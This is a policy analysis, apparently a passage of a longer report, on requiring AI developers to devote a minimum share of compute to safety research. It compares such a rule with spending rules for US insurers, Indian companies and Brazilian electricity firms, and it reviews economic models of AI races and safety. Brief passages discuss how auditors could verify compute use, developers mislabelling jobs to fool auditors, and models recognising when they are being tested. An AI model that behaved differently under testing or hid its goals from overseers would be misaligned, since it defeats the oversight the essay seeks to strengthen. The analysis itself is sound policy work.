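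Cloud providers know how many chips each customer rents, of what kind and for how long, so they could confirm the total from which a developer's safety share is calculated. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, it is or will soon be possible to verify how much compute a developer has and how the developer divides it between training and inference. The brief also describes a system in which developers would notify a government before training a highly capable model, and cloud providers would confirm that the government had been notified before renting out the chips. A regulator could extend this system by having providers report each developer's total chip-hours.

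Providers would find it much harder to see what the work was for. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes tamper-detecting power meters and network monitors that show how much energy chips use and how they communicate. These devices can't reveal what the chips are computing. Developers can also rent chips in other countries to escape monitoring. Google runs its own data centres, so a regulator would have no independent provider to ask about much of its compute.

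Other technology could make the records more reliable. The AI Futures Project suggests using cryptographic proofs and secure areas on chips, which would make the records hard for a company to falsify without physically tampering with its machines. It also suggests using AI systems as auditors, because a company could let them read its secrets and then have their memories wiped. These tools might prove that a job ran as recorded, but someone would still have to decide whether it was safety research.

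No frontier developer appears to have had its safety share independently audited, so nobody knows how well these methods would work on a company that was trying to cheat. Dean and Larsen consider their basic method too weak to verify a slowdown in that case, but they argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of total compute, a developer with a true safety share of 19 percent could still report 25 percent.

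A trial would help show how a regulator could check compliance. The AI Futures Project would rather test an actual safety minimum, but it suggests that governments could instead set up the verification without enforcing anything. In either trial, a company could deliberately mislabel some of its jobs to see how many the auditors caught.

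## What have minimum-spending rules done in other industries?

Governments already impose spending minimums on health insurers in the United States, large companies in India and electricity companies in Brazil. These rules have changed how companies spend money, but there is much less evidence that they have benefited the public.

| | US health insurers | Large companies in India | Electricity companies in Brazil |
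|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 80% or 85% of premiums, after taxes and fees | 2% of average profit over the past three years | 0.5% to 1% of net operating revenue |
| Must go to | Medical care and quality improvement | Social projects | Research and development |
| Who reports | The insurer, every year | The board of directors, every year | The company, on its projects |
| Who checks | The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), a federal agency | The Ministry of Corporate Affairs | ANEEL, the electricity regulator |
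| If a company falls short | It refunds the difference to customers | Since 2021, it must pay the difference into a government fund or face a fine | It still owes the money, with interest, and ANEEL can fine it |

### The medical loss ratio

American insurers call the claims they pay "losses", so the share of premiums that goes to medical care is known as the medical loss ratio. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 set a minimum for this ratio to limit how much insurers could keep for profit, marketing and salaries. Leaving aside some technical adjustments, the calculation in eCFR's *Formula for calculating an issuer's medical loss ratio*, part of the official online collection of federal regulations, is

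medical loss ratio = (claims + quality improvement) / (premiums − taxes and fees)

The minimum is 80 percent for insurance sold to individuals and small employers and 85 percent for large employers. Insurers calculate the ratio separately for each state and market, so a high ratio in Texas can't make up for a low one in Ohio. If an insurer collected $100 million in premiums from individuals in one state, after taxes and fees, and spent $79 million on their care, it would have to refund $1 million.

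Insurers now use a three-year average, so one unusual year doesn't determine whether they owe refunds, but the averaging also delays refunds. *2026 Medical Loss Ratio Rebates* (McGough, Ortaliza and Cox, 2026) reports that refunds peaked at $2.5 billion in 2020, largely because insurers had earned high margins in 2018. Insurers had refunded a total of $14.4 billion before 2026 and expected to refund another $759 million that year.

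The federal minimum replaced much weaker state rules. Before 2010, 29 states had some minimum, according to *Regulating Markups in U.S. Health Insurance* (Cicala, Lieber and Marone, 2018), but state regulators mostly looked at insurers' forecasts when approving premiums and didn't check what insurers later spent. Even in states with a minimum of 75 percent or more, over 40 percent of people with individual insurance in 2010 had a plan that didn't meet it. The federal rule uses actual spending, and the refund follows automatically from the insurer's own report.

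### Disputes over quality improvement

Congress let insurers count spending on quality improvement towards the ratio so that they wouldn't cut useful programmes to meet it. To qualify, an activity must improve health in ways that can be "objectively measured" and be based on medical evidence, according to eCFR's *Activities that improve health care quality*. Examples include reducing infections and planning patients' discharge so that they don't have to return to hospital.

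The regulation also lists 14 exclusions, including marketing, fraud prevention and anything designed mainly to control costs. The last covers every activity the regulation doesn't expressly include, unless the government approves it. The insurer therefore has to make the case for a doubtful expense.

Insurers still found ways to inflate the figure. Davenport's *Questionable Quality Improvement Expenses Drive Proposed Changes to Medical Loss Ratio Reporting* describes how CMS discovered that some had included lobbying, entertainment and travel. Others, whenever they were about to miss the minimum, paid bonuses to doctors and hospitals whether or not patients had received better care. In some cases these bonuses raised reported claims by 30 to 40 percent.

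An insurer would rather pay a hospital than refund the same amount to its customers. Suppose it has $100 million in premiums and $75 million in claims. It can refund $5 million to customers or pay $5 million in bonuses to a hospital, and it loses the money either way. But the bonus buys goodwill from a hospital that the insurer has to bargain with next year. If the insurer's parent company owns the hospital, the group keeps the money.

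CMS's *HHS Notice of Benefit and Payment Parameters for 2023 Final Rule* (2022) tightened the rules so that insurers can now count only expenses directly related to quality improvement. The salary of a nurse who coordinates patients' care qualifies, but a share of the company's office rent or computer systems doesn't. Bonuses count only if they are tied to documented standards of care.

CMS had earlier tried to avoid the classification problem. Insurers had reported spending an average of 0.8 percent of premiums on quality improvement between 2011 and 2015, so the agency let every insurer claim 0.8 percent without keeping records. An insurer that spent 79.5 percent of premiums on claims and had no quality programmes could report 80.3 percent and owe no rebate.

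Several plaintiffs challenged this shortcut, arguing that it lowered the minimum from 80 to 79.2 percent. The U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland (2021) agreed that the law required insurers to report what they had actually spent. Democracy Forward, the legal group that represented the plaintiffs, listed the provision among four that the court struck down.

Better definitions haven't ended the confusion over which quality expenses count. Similar ratios apply to private insurers that run Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. In its *Ohio Medicaid Managed Care Medical Loss Ratio Audit* (2025), CMS told Ohio to revise its instructions on which quality expenses these insurers could include in the ratio, 15 years after the original federal definition.

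### Whether insurers cut overheads or let claims rise

An insurer below the minimum can comply by lowering premiums or by paying more in claims. The rule makes the second option more attractive than it looks. If C is the amount an insurer pays in claims and k is the minimum ratio, then, ignoring taxes and quality spending, its premiums can't exceed C / k. The most it can keep for overheads and profit is

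C / k − C = C × (1 − k) / k

If an insurer must spend at least 80 percent of its premiums on claims, the most it can keep is an amount equal to a quarter of its claims. Every extra dollar of claims therefore lets it keep another 25 cents, provided that customers will pay the higher premium. An insurer below the minimum also has little reason to negotiate lower prices with hospitals, because it would have to refund the savings.

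Cicala and colleagues tested this with data on American insurers from 2005 to 2013. They compared insurers whose average ratio was below the new minimum in the five years before the law with insurers that were already above it. If the two groups had been on steady trends, a sudden change in the gap between them in 2011 would probably be due to the rule.

In the individual insurance market, claims per customer at the affected insurers rose by about 7 percent more than expected, and by about 11 percent more in the third year. Premiums fell by an estimated 2.5 percent, but the margin of error ranged from a fall of about 7 percent to a rise of about 2 percent. In the employer market, claims rose by an estimated 2 percent, but the estimate is too uncertain to rule out no change.

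Administrative costs at the affected insurers fell by about 13 percent. This estimate is weaker because the data on these costs began only in 2010, so the economists couldn't check earlier trends. Insurers seem to have both raised claims and cut administrative costs, but they raised claims by far more. For the average insurer, a 7 percent rise in annual claims of $1,645 per customer is about $115, while the fall in administrative costs is about $40.

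Cicala and colleagues considered whether the law had brought these insurers sicker customers. Even if the insurers had gained 20 percent more customers, near the upper limit of what the data allow, the new customers would have had to cost 42 percent more than existing ones to explain the result. Relabelling doesn't explain it either, because accounting adjustments added only about 2 percentage points more to the ratio at insurers that would otherwise have owed refunds.

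The study can't show whether the extra claims helped patients. Insurers may have offered more generous coverage or paid hospitals higher prices for the same care. Marone told the American Economic Association that some of the money probably lowered patients' own costs. If so, the rule helped customers, though not in the way Congress intended.

### India's 2 percent rule

India's Companies Act of 2013 requires companies to spend money on social projects if they have annual profit of at least 50 million rupees, turnover of at least 10 billion or net worth of at least 5 billion. Only Mauritius had previously required this, according to Sharma's *Mandating spending on Corporate Social Responsibility (CSR) through The Company Act, 2013*.

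The law lists qualifying causes, such as education, hunger relief and the environment. Its rules exclude a company's normal business and projects that benefit only its own employees. A software company can count spending on a village school but not on a training course for its programmers.

At first, the duty was to "comply or explain". A company with an average profit of 10 billion rupees, for example, owed 200 million. If it spent only 150 million, its board had to explain the shortfall in its annual report, and the company could then keep the remaining 50 million. Two years after the law took effect, 37 of India's 100 largest companies were still spending less than 2 percent, according to an auditor's count reported by Columbia Business School.

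Amendments that took effect in January 2021 made the duty binding. The company in the example now has to pay the missing 50 million rupees into a government fund within six months of the end of the financial year. If the money is set aside for an unfinished project, the company can instead put it in a special bank account and spend it within three years. A company that does neither faces a fine of twice the unspent amount, up to 10 million rupees (a little over $100,000).

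Because the fine is capped at 10 million rupees, it wouldn't by itself deter a large company, whose required spending could be far higher. Directors have other reasons to comply, since officers can be fined personally and the shortfall appears in a public report. A company that spends more than required can count the excess toward the next three years' requirements, so average spending may settle close to 2 percent even if it varies a lot from year to year.

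The mandate clearly brought in some money. *The Institutionalization of Corporate Contributions to the SDGs in India* (Matsumoto, 2024) credits it with turning voluntary contributions into a formal duty for large businesses and giving social spending a real boost. But total spending can rise even if the companies that used to give the most start giving less.

Rajgopal and Tantri (2023), in *Does a Government Mandate Crowd Out Voluntary Corporate Social Responsibility?*, used data from a private research centre and the Ministry of Corporate Affairs to track companies' spending before and after the mandate. Companies that had voluntarily spent money on social projects reduced their spending once the law covered them. An earlier version of the study put the fall at 67 percent, according to Columbia Business School.

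Rajgopal and Tantri argue that voluntary spending, such as paying for schools, had signaled that a company was generous. Once every large company had to spend, doing so showed only that it obeyed the law. The companies that had given voluntarily increased their advertising, probably to make up for the lost signal, but their share prices and operating performance still declined. Columbia Business School reported one executive's comment that boards had stopped discussing what their company did and now asked "does it count as CSR" (corporate social responsibility).

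The study is good evidence that a minimum can reduce voluntary spending, but 67 percent may be too high. Companies had no official definition of social spending before the mandate, so their earlier figures may include items they later had to leave out. The result also covers all companies that gave voluntarily, not only those that gave more than 2 percent. A company that had been giving 1 percent should have increased its spending under the new rule.

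A regulator who checks only for compliance can miss crowding-out. Suppose two companies have equal profits, and before the law one gave 4 percent of them and the other gave nothing. If both now give exactly 2 percent, the regulator can report full compliance even though total spending hasn't changed.

Less is known about what the projects in India achieved. Since 2021, companies that must spend at least 100 million rupees a year under the rule have had to commission independent assessments of their larger projects. These can show whether a school taught its pupils well, but not easily whether the money would have done more good elsewhere.

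### Brazil's electricity research

Brazil's rule is the closest of the three to a safety spending minimum, because it requires companies to pay for research. Under Câmara dos Deputados' *Lei Nº 9.991* (2000), electricity distributors must spend at least 0.5 percent of their net operating revenue on research and development and another 0.5 percent on energy efficiency. Companies that generate or transmit electricity must also fund research.

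According to TCU, Brazil's federal audit court, companies spend 40 percent of the research money on projects regulated by ANEEL, while another 40 percent goes to a national science fund and 20 percent to the energy ministry. A distributor with revenue of 10 billion reais would owe at least 50 million reais for research but would choose projects worth only 20 million, and the rest would go to the fund and the ministry, much like a tax.

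A company usually proposes its own projects, often with a university. In the 2010s, ANEEL judged most projects after they were finished, scoring their originality, usefulness, relevance and costs. If it rejected some of the spending, the company had to put that amount back into its research account and spend it on something else.

Approving projects afterwards means the regulator doesn't have to predict which research will succeed, and it lets companies start quickly. But companies can't be sure their spending will count toward the minimum. A cautious company may prefer a project that looks like those ANEEL has accepted before to one that might fail but teach something useful.

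Researchers found that the 32 distributors they examined met the 0.5 percent minimum, so ANEEL seems to have got companies to spend the money. The programme had invested more than 7.5 billion reais by about its twentieth year. The benefits to Brazil are harder to establish. ANEEL's internal auditors found failings in how it ran the programme, and TCU later examined whether it had corrected them.

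Reviewers have repeatedly proposed changes to the programme. *Sugestões de aprimoramento ao modelo de fomento à PD&I do Setor Elétrico* (2015), from CGEE, a Brazilian centre for science policy, suggested improving how the programme supports research. *Programa de P&D da ANEEL* (Castro, Cassiolato and colleagues, 2022) proposed a programme better suited to the network of companies, professors and universities that do the work. Soon afterwards, ANEEL revised all its main procedures and adopted an innovation plan for 2024 to 2028 (ANEEL, 2023).

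A Brazilian law of 2021 also diverted part of the research money, including balances that companies hadn't committed to any project, to keep electricity bills down. A company can hold money for research without having research worth paying for, and unspent balances are an obvious target for politicians under pressure to lower prices.

The electricity rules also appeared to reduce the value that investors placed on reported research spending, according to data on 440 listed Brazilian companies from 2011 to 2015. Compulsory research may have been worth less to the companies, or investors may learn little from a figure that the law largely determines. Either way, the finding does not show whether the research helped the public, since a company's shareholders may gain nothing from a discovery that benefits the whole industry.

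### Definitions, bunching and results

The American rule has the strictest definition, but it applies to quality improvement, which accounts for only about 1 percent of premiums. Nearly everything else that insurers count is claims, which an auditor can check against documents from outside the insurer, such as hospital bills. India's definition is much broader, though it excludes normal business, which removes most work that companies would have done for profit. Brazil relies more on the regulator's opinion of each project.

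Economists call it "bunching" when companies cluster around a legal threshold. In the American market for individual health insurance, 52 percent of customers had an insurer with a spending ratio below 80 percent in 2010. By 2013 only 30 percent did, and a new cluster of insurers had formed around 80 percent. Insurers that were already well above the minimum hardly changed their ratios.

Indian companies that used to donate voluntarily did cut back, however. A likely reason for the difference is that American insurers' high ratios came from sick customers, tough competitors or both, which the new rule didn't change. Indian companies could cut their donations at will, and had lost part of their reason for making them. In Brazil, state-owned distributors spent more on research than private ones in most years, which suggests that the minimum didn't pull every company down to the same level.

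Bunching can also fade as a market changes. According to Zhao, the average ratio for individual insurance rose from 84.1 percent in 2011 to 92.9 percent in 2016. McGough and colleagues calculated that in 2025 insurers spent an average of 93 percent of individual premiums on claims alone. A minimum of 80 percent can't explain most of this rise.

There is no strong evidence that any of these rules improved outcomes. The American rule didn't clearly lower premiums, and the best study of it didn't measure health. Indian companies paid for more social projects, but nobody has shown that these did more good than the giving they replaced. Brazil's research rule applied to nearly all large electricity companies at the same time, so there are few similar companies without the rule to compare them with.

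### Where the comparison with AI fails

Safety research has no market price, because frontier developers do most of it themselves and don't sell the results. If an insurer pays $40,000 for a hip replacement, a regulator can find out what other insurers pay for one. If a developer reports that an interpretability project cost $10 million, the regulator has no comparable price to help judge whether the same work should have cost $2 million. Developers could therefore have at least as strong an incentive as health insurers to let costs rise, and the increases could be much harder to detect.

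Safety research also has no settled measure of success. A hospital can count infections and readmissions, and an electricity company can count power cuts. AI developers have many safety tests, but about half of those in one large comparison mainly tracked how capable a model was. A rule that copied the American demand for objectively measured improvement would favour work that raises a test score. It might exclude research into whether models can hide their goals, because nobody knows in advance what a good result would look like.

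The classification problem is also larger for AI safety spending. American officials spent more than a decade arguing over how to classify an item worth about 1 percent of premiums. In the earlier example of a developer with a $6 billion R&D budget, counting the disputed items raised the safety share from 4 to 34 percent.

The American rule had a different purpose, so its results don't transfer directly. Congress wanted cheaper insurance, so a rise in claims was a disappointing way to comply. A legislature that imposed a safety minimum would want companies to spend more, but the rule would succeed only if the extra money bought more or better research. The insurance study couldn't settle the equivalent question about the rise in claims.

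Governments would also need to think more about what to base the minimum on. India's depends on profit, but AI developers can grow very quickly while losing money. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic's compute bill alone was twice its revenue, so a minimum based on its profit for that period would have required no safety spending. The American penalty also has no obvious equivalent for AI. An insurer that spends too little on care can refund its customers because they have overpaid. But the people at risk from an unsafe AI model may never have bought anything from its developer, so a government would have to choose who received the shortfall, as India did with its fund.

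A safety minimum would also be much harder to study. Cicala and colleagues could compare 54 insurers below the minimum with 125 above it in the individual market alone, using six years of figures from before the rule. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and almost none have published the share of their resources that goes to safety. Economists would have no earlier trend for comparison unless developers began reporting comparable figures well before a minimum took effect.

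## Would a spending minimum make AI safer, and how high should it be?

A spending minimum would probably make AI somewhat safer if companies used the extra resources for worthwhile research. Economic models give good reasons to expect competing developers to spend too little on safety without regulation. The models' estimates of how much would be enough vary widely, and none supports one-third in particular.

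### Why developers might spend too little

The argument for a minimum is that a developer that considers only its own losses will spend too little on preventing disasters. If a model helped someone release a deadly virus, its developer might go bankrupt, but most of the harm would fall on people who had never bought anything from the company. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, calls these effects on outsiders "huge" and thinks the result without government intervention is almost certainly inefficient.

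This reasoning is weaker for everyday failures. Customers notice when a model deletes their files, and they can switch to a competitor. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition should lead companies to invest considerably in preventing many types of accident. It finds that companies neglect forward-looking research on catastrophes, and cites reports that leading companies have rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities. The case for a spending minimum is therefore strongest for research on catastrophes.

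Developers might not be careful enough even if all the harm from a disaster fell on them. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which a catastrophe would hit every competitor equally, and finds that a higher risk doesn't stop them from racing. It also cites Growiec and Prettner, who found that people become more impatient as extinction risk rises, and so invest less in reducing it.

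The next step in the argument is that competition punishes any company that slows down alone. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, assume that a developer's chance of winning the race equals its model's performance divided by the combined performance of all the competing models. In one of their scenarios, performance grows with the square root of the compute used to improve it. Suppose two developers each have 100 units of compute and use 10 of them for safety, so each has a 50 percent chance of winning. If one of them raises its safety share to a third, its chance falls to

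√66.7 / (√66.7 + √90) ≈ 46%

If a law makes both of them do so, each has a 50 percent chance again. Their safety compute has more than tripled, and neither has fallen behind the other.

Companies can sometimes hold back on AI development without a law. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh model two companies that choose how fast to develop AI while safety improves at a fixed rate. Once the leading model becomes too capable for existing safety measures, a disaster could permanently end both companies' profits. Two equally advanced companies both pause if they are slightly past the safe level, but race if they are far past it. Both could still race even if safety improved faster, so a spending minimum that only sped up safety research might not be enough to prevent a race.

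The last step, that a common rule removes the penalty for slowing down, holds only among the companies the rule covers. If a third developer, based abroad and with the same compute, kept its safety share at 10 percent while the other two raised theirs to one-third, its chance of winning would rise from 33 to 37 percent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) accepts that regulation can sometimes control a race to the bottom, but points out that this is difficult across borders. Opponents of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, already warn about losing ground to competitors.

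The AI Futures Project thinks the US has some room to slow down. It estimates that the US leads China by about four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped completely. China would slow down too, because much of its progress comes from using American algorithms and training on the outputs of American models. A safety minimum would slow American companies much less than a complete stop, but China could still catch up if the rule lasted for years and no other country adopted one.

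### The safety tax

Even a rule that covered every developer would help only if safety research could keep up with capability. Jensen and colleagues study this through the "safety tax", the extra cost of deploying an AI system that follows human values instead of an equally capable one that doesn't. They measure a developer's safety by its odds of not causing a disaster, so odds of 1 mean a 50 percent chance and odds of 3 mean 75 percent. If S is safety compute and C is the compute used to improve performance, then

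performance = B × C^β

odds = A × S^α / performance^θ

Here α and β measure how much additional compute helps safety and performance, and A and B are constants. The safety tax depends on θ. If θ is positive, a more capable model is harder to make safe. But θ can be negative, as it might be for self-driving cars, because few customers would buy a car that performed well but wasn't safe.

Jensen and colleagues found that, for identical developers, more expensive compute makes AI safer only if θ is greater than α/β. Otherwise, companies cut back on safety research that was more than keeping pace with capability. A tax on AI chips could therefore make AI safer or more dangerous, depending on how θ compares with α/β, which nobody has measured.

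The same condition matters for a spending minimum. Suppose α and β are both one-half, and a developer doubles its compute while keeping its safety share constant. Its odds of avoiding disaster rise by 19 percent if θ is 0.5 and fall by 16 percent if θ is 1.5. In the second case, a company could meet the same minimum every year and still become more dangerous as it grew.

Raising the safety share helps in this model, provided that θ isn't negative. With θ at 1 and total compute unchanged, moving from a 10 percent share to a third multiplies the odds of avoiding disaster by 2.1. A developer that started with a 50 percent chance of avoiding disaster would have a 68 percent chance. But the odds keep improving as the share rises towards 100 percent, so the formula doesn't identify a best share. The best share depends on how much performance society is willing to give up.

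Jensen and colleagues also found that a large enough subsidy for one developer makes a disaster extremely unlikely, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can spend its cheap compute on safety. A small subsidy can raise the risk of disaster by making the race closer. Even a subsidy for a developer that is only somewhat more cautious than its rivals often reduces safety. A government that rewarded companies with cheap compute for exceeding a safety minimum might therefore do harm.

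These results depend on the strong assumptions that developers know everything about each other, no company can enter or leave the race, and compute is the only input. The evidence that safety improves predictably with compute comes from only some safety benchmarks.

### Gan's model of a safety share

Gan asks where the compute for extra safety research should come from and when a developer should use it. His model covers the 18 months in which AI progresses from fully automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts at almost everything. One developer starts with 50 percent of its compute in capability research, 5 percent in safety research and 45 percent serving customers. A regulator tries to minimize the chance that people permanently lose control of AI, while limiting how much service customers lose and without delaying any advance in capability by more than 12 months.

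Some of the danger grows with every month the developer spends at a given level of capability, because a model in use has repeated chances to do harm. The rest comes from each increase in capability, however long it takes. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, K, that reduces both kinds:

risk per month = risk without that knowledge × e^(−K)

Half of the learning at the start requires no dedicated compute, since a company can learn from the models it already runs. The other half has diminishing returns. If s is safety's share of compute, the speed of learning compared with the start is

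½ + ½ × √(s / 5%)

Nearly tripling the share, from 5 to 14.8 percent, therefore speeds up learning by only 36 percent.

The developer can take the extra compute from customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers reduces their service for 18 months, but better models still arrive on time. Taking it from capability research slows progress, which allows more safety knowledge to build up before each new danger. The developer also spends longer at each level of capability, and customers wait longer for the finished system.

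The better source of compute depends mainly on what happens to the chips that capability research frees when it ends. If customers can use all of them immediately, their share of compute rises to 95 percent. A delay then hurts them a lot, so they lose less overall by giving up some compute during the 18 months. If they can't use more than their original 45 percent, a delay does them little harm, and it is better to slow capability research. With Gan's starting assumptions, the two options are equally good when customers' share rises to 63.5 percent.

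A large safety programme should take compute from capability research as well as from customers, because customers lose more with each additional chip they give up. A small cut to capability research also causes less delay when that research uses most of the compute. In Gan's model, capability research is the better source whenever its share of compute is above 64 percent. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, up from at least 62 percent in 2025. Those uses include serving free users and the company's own use of Claude, so the share spent on research could be above or below 64 percent.

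If a company had to use a minimum share of its total compute for safety, it could choose which other use to take the chips from. It would probably choose the less profitable one, even if taking them from the other would reduce risk more.

### Why early safety research does more

In his main example, Gan lets customers lose 11.5 percent of the services they would otherwise have received during the 18 months. If the developer uses this allowance to raise its safety share to a constant 14.8 percent, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 58 percent. If it concentrates the safety research early, the probability falls to 51 percent with the same loss of services. In this second case, the safety share starts above one-third and drops to 5 percent by the time AI is halfway to the final level of capability.

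Early research does more because its results protect against all the later dangers. It also takes less service away from customers, because each percentage point of compute provides less service when the developer has fewer chips and weaker models. A simple schedule of about 26 percent of compute for the first three-tenths of the way, then 5 percent, lowers the probability to 52 percent.

The AI Futures Project's plan is nearly the reverse, starting at about 5 percent and moving to 25 percent later. More capable AI systems might make later safety research more productive, but in Gan's model this could justify shifting compute to later work only if productivity more than tripled over the 18 months. The two approaches are compatible if governments test a low minimum before the 18 months begin and raise it sharply when they do.

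A regulator would also have to choose a share without knowing how well safety research works. Gan tests the effect of this uncertainty under 13 sets of assumptions. In the ten where safety work doesn't advance capability, a constant share chosen without that knowledge is almost as good as the best constant share chosen with full knowledge. In the main example, the probability of catastrophe is at most 0.15 percentage points higher. The regulator knows in advance what each share will cost customers, and nearly the same share is best whether safety research is productive or not.

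The loss can reach 5.9 points when safety work also advances capability. Better models then arrive sooner and make up for some of the service that customers lost, so a regulator who knew this could have required more safety research for the same overall loss of service. These comparisons include only constant shares, so they don't count the almost seven points that the developer loses by spreading its safety work evenly instead of doing more of it early.

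The fall from 75 to 51 percent depends on assumed risks and isn't an estimate of what a real rule would achieve. Gan took the 75 percent from an example by the AI Futures Project, along with its judgement that careful regulation could reduce the risk to 40 percent. He then assumed that a 12-month pause in capability research would produce that reduction, and calculated how productive safety research would have to be for that to happen. If the pause reduced the risk only to 50 percent, the early-spending rule would lower it to 58 percent instead of 51. If the risk started at 25 percent and the pause cut it in the same proportion, the rule would lower it to 14 percent.

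The model also leaves out some of the hardest problems for a real regulator. It includes only one developer, so it doesn't cover how rivals would react, and it assumes the regulator can see exactly how that developer uses its compute.

### How much society should spend

Jones starts from what people already pay to avoid the risk of death. US government agencies typically value preventing one death at about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than annual US GDP per person (about $85,000). Jones compares this with the COVID-19 pandemic, when the US gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP to deal with a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent.

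The value of avoiding a risk is only an upper limit on what to spend, because the spending might not work. Jones gives a rule of thumb:

safety spending / all other spending = effectiveness × risk × value of life

In his cautious example, a 1 percent increase in spending lowers the risk by 0.01 percent of its level, the risk is 1 percent, and an average person's remaining life is worth 180 years of consumption. Multiplying 0.01, 0.01 and 180 gives 1.8 percent.

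His full model assumes a single risk of extinction after ten years. In the main case, the risk is 1 percent, spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year, which reduces the risk to 0.67 percent. That figure counts only the welfare of people alive today, and it rises to 29.5 percent of GDP if one future generation also counts.

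Jones doesn't claim to know the correct inputs, so he ran the model 10 million times with different values. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 percent of GDP and was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs. In a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. It would also be zero in the main case if spending were a fifth as effective. Jones told Gilson (2026) that he couldn't give an exact figure.

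Jones's results support a large public effort, but they don't imply a particular share of a developer's budget. One percent of GDP is about $290 billion a year, or $850 per American. That is about 16 times Anthropic's annual spending on compute at its early 2026 rate. If Jones is right, a minimum that applied only to developers would provide far too little, and taxpayers would have to fund most of the work. He asks whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for safety research, but doesn't answer.

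### Objections to a minimum

The objection that resources are only inputs applies to spending minimums as well as to disclosure. It matters a great deal in Jones's model, where the best level of spending depends heavily on whether the spending works. Defenders can reply that results are hard to measure and that even a good safety team needs chips. This is convincing for a team like Leike's at OpenAI, but less so for a company that already has plenty of chips and lacks good ideas for using them.

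Skilled researchers are also scarce. Jensen and colleagues modelled compute partly because companies can buy chips more easily than they can hire researchers when prices change. If a new law tripled safety budgets within a year, the number of experienced safety researchers wouldn't triple. Companies would try to hire them from one another, from universities and from the organisations that test their models. Some of the money would go to higher salaries for the same people, and outside evaluators might lose the staff they need to check the companies' work.

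A gradual increase in the minimum would give companies time to train safety researchers. They could also retrain their capability researchers, who have many of the same skills, and this would slow capability research. AI agents can do some safety research, but people still have to choose worthwhile questions and check the answers.

Companies that already spend more than the minimum may also cut back to it, as some companies in India did when a law set a minimum for spending on social causes. This risk is greatest when the minimum is low. A company that gave safety 6 percent of its compute could cut back under a 5 percent minimum and tell its employees that it was following the law. Fewer companies would be above a one-third minimum, so fewer could cut back. Regulators could publish each company's actual share so that those above the minimum still got credit for it. They could also raise the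 minimum over time, but companies that expected this might limit their safety spending to avoid setting a higher standard for themselves.

The objection that matters most in Gan's model is that safety findings can speed up capability research. The AI Futures Project assumes, in effect, that a chip used for safety research advances capabilities a fifth as much as one used directly for capability research, and Gan tests the same ratio. With a constant safety share of 14.5 percent, taken from chips that would otherwise serve customers, this effect raises the probability of catastrophe only from 58.1 to 58.7 percent.

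The real ratio could be much higher if companies chose safety projects for their commercial value. In the extreme case, safety work would advance capability as much as ordinary capability research does. Raising the safety share from 5 to 14.5 percent with chips that would otherwise serve customers would then increase the compute that advances capability by 17 percent. If the chips came from capability research instead, the total compute advancing capability would stay the same.

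### Rules aimed at outcomes

A government could instead limit the danger and let companies decide how much to spend. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers should have to prove that their activities keep certain risks below levels set by a regulator. The argument and evidence they present are called a safety case. The paper's examples include a limit of 1 in 100,000 for AI-enabled biological weapons and for a widespread loss of control. The evidence could come from a model's behaviour, internal workings and training, and from the company's security and emergency plans.

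The main advantage of an outcome rule is that it rewards efficiency. A developer that found a way to make its models safer at half the cost could keep the savings, whereas a spending minimum would require it to spend them on something else.

However, no developer can currently prove that the chance of losing control of its models is below 1 in 100,000. Designers of American nuclear reactors have to show that serious core damage would happen less than once in 10,000 years, and engineers understand reactors far better than anyone understands large AI models. Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that research on models' internal workings had not yet produced findings that could meaningfully strengthen a safety case, and warn that models can sometimes recognise when someone is testing them. Strictly enforcing such a limit today would probably stop frontier development.

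A looser limit is easier to meet but allows much more danger. If three companies each ran the AI Futures Project's example risk of 1 percent per month for 18 months, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

1 − 0.99^54 ≈ 42%

By comparison, US aviation rules allow at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Choosing an acceptable level of risk is therefore at least as hard as choosing what share of spending should go to safety.

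Liability would make companies pay after harm occurs, so a regulator wouldn't have to predict the harm. Liability should work well when the damage is modest and the cause is clear, but it would do much less to prevent a catastrophe. At Jones's $10 million per life, an accident that killed a million people would do $10 trillion of damage, more than any developer could pay. The owners can't lose more than the company is worth, so they have no financial reason to prevent damage beyond that amount. Compulsory insurance would make companies pay something in advance, but insurers have no record of such disasters to base a price on.

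Outcome rules and spending minimums can support each other. A risk limit gives companies a reason to choose research that reduces danger, and a spending minimum funds long-term work that could make a reliable safety case possible.

### Whether disclosure would be enough

A law could require companies to publish their safety shares but let them decide how much to spend. This would cost much less than a minimum and wouldn't force anyone to fund useless research. It might also raise spending, because researchers could choose to work for companies with higher shares, and a company that spent more than its rivals could prove it.

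Disclosure doesn't remove the competitive penalty. In the earlier example, a developer that alone raised its safety share to one third would still be less likely to win, even if everyone knew why. The most influential readers of the disclosures may also prefer less safety spending. Investors who learned that a company used a third of its R&D budget for safety might ask why its rivals managed with 5 percent.

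Research on a related kind of disclosure supports a similar conclusion. Jensen and colleagues cite work by Emery-Xu and others, who found that revealing developers' capabilities usually reduces risk, except in an intensely competitive race where a company can almost guarantee victory by cutting corners. If disclosing safety spending has a similar effect, it would help least when companies are under the most pressure to cut corners.

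The AI Futures Project doubts that companies will publish their compute allocations voluntarily, because doing so isn't in their competitive interest. Confidential reporting may be easier to achieve, since many companies have begun sharing information about risk with METR for its *Frontier Risk Report*.

Disclosure alone would probably increase safety spending much less than a high minimum would, but it would give a government much of the information it needs to set a minimum. After two or three years of comparable figures, officials would know whether a 10 percent minimum would change anything. They could also check whether companies that increased their safety share found more problems before releasing their models, although a handful of companies could provide only weak evidence.

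### Does anything point to one-third?

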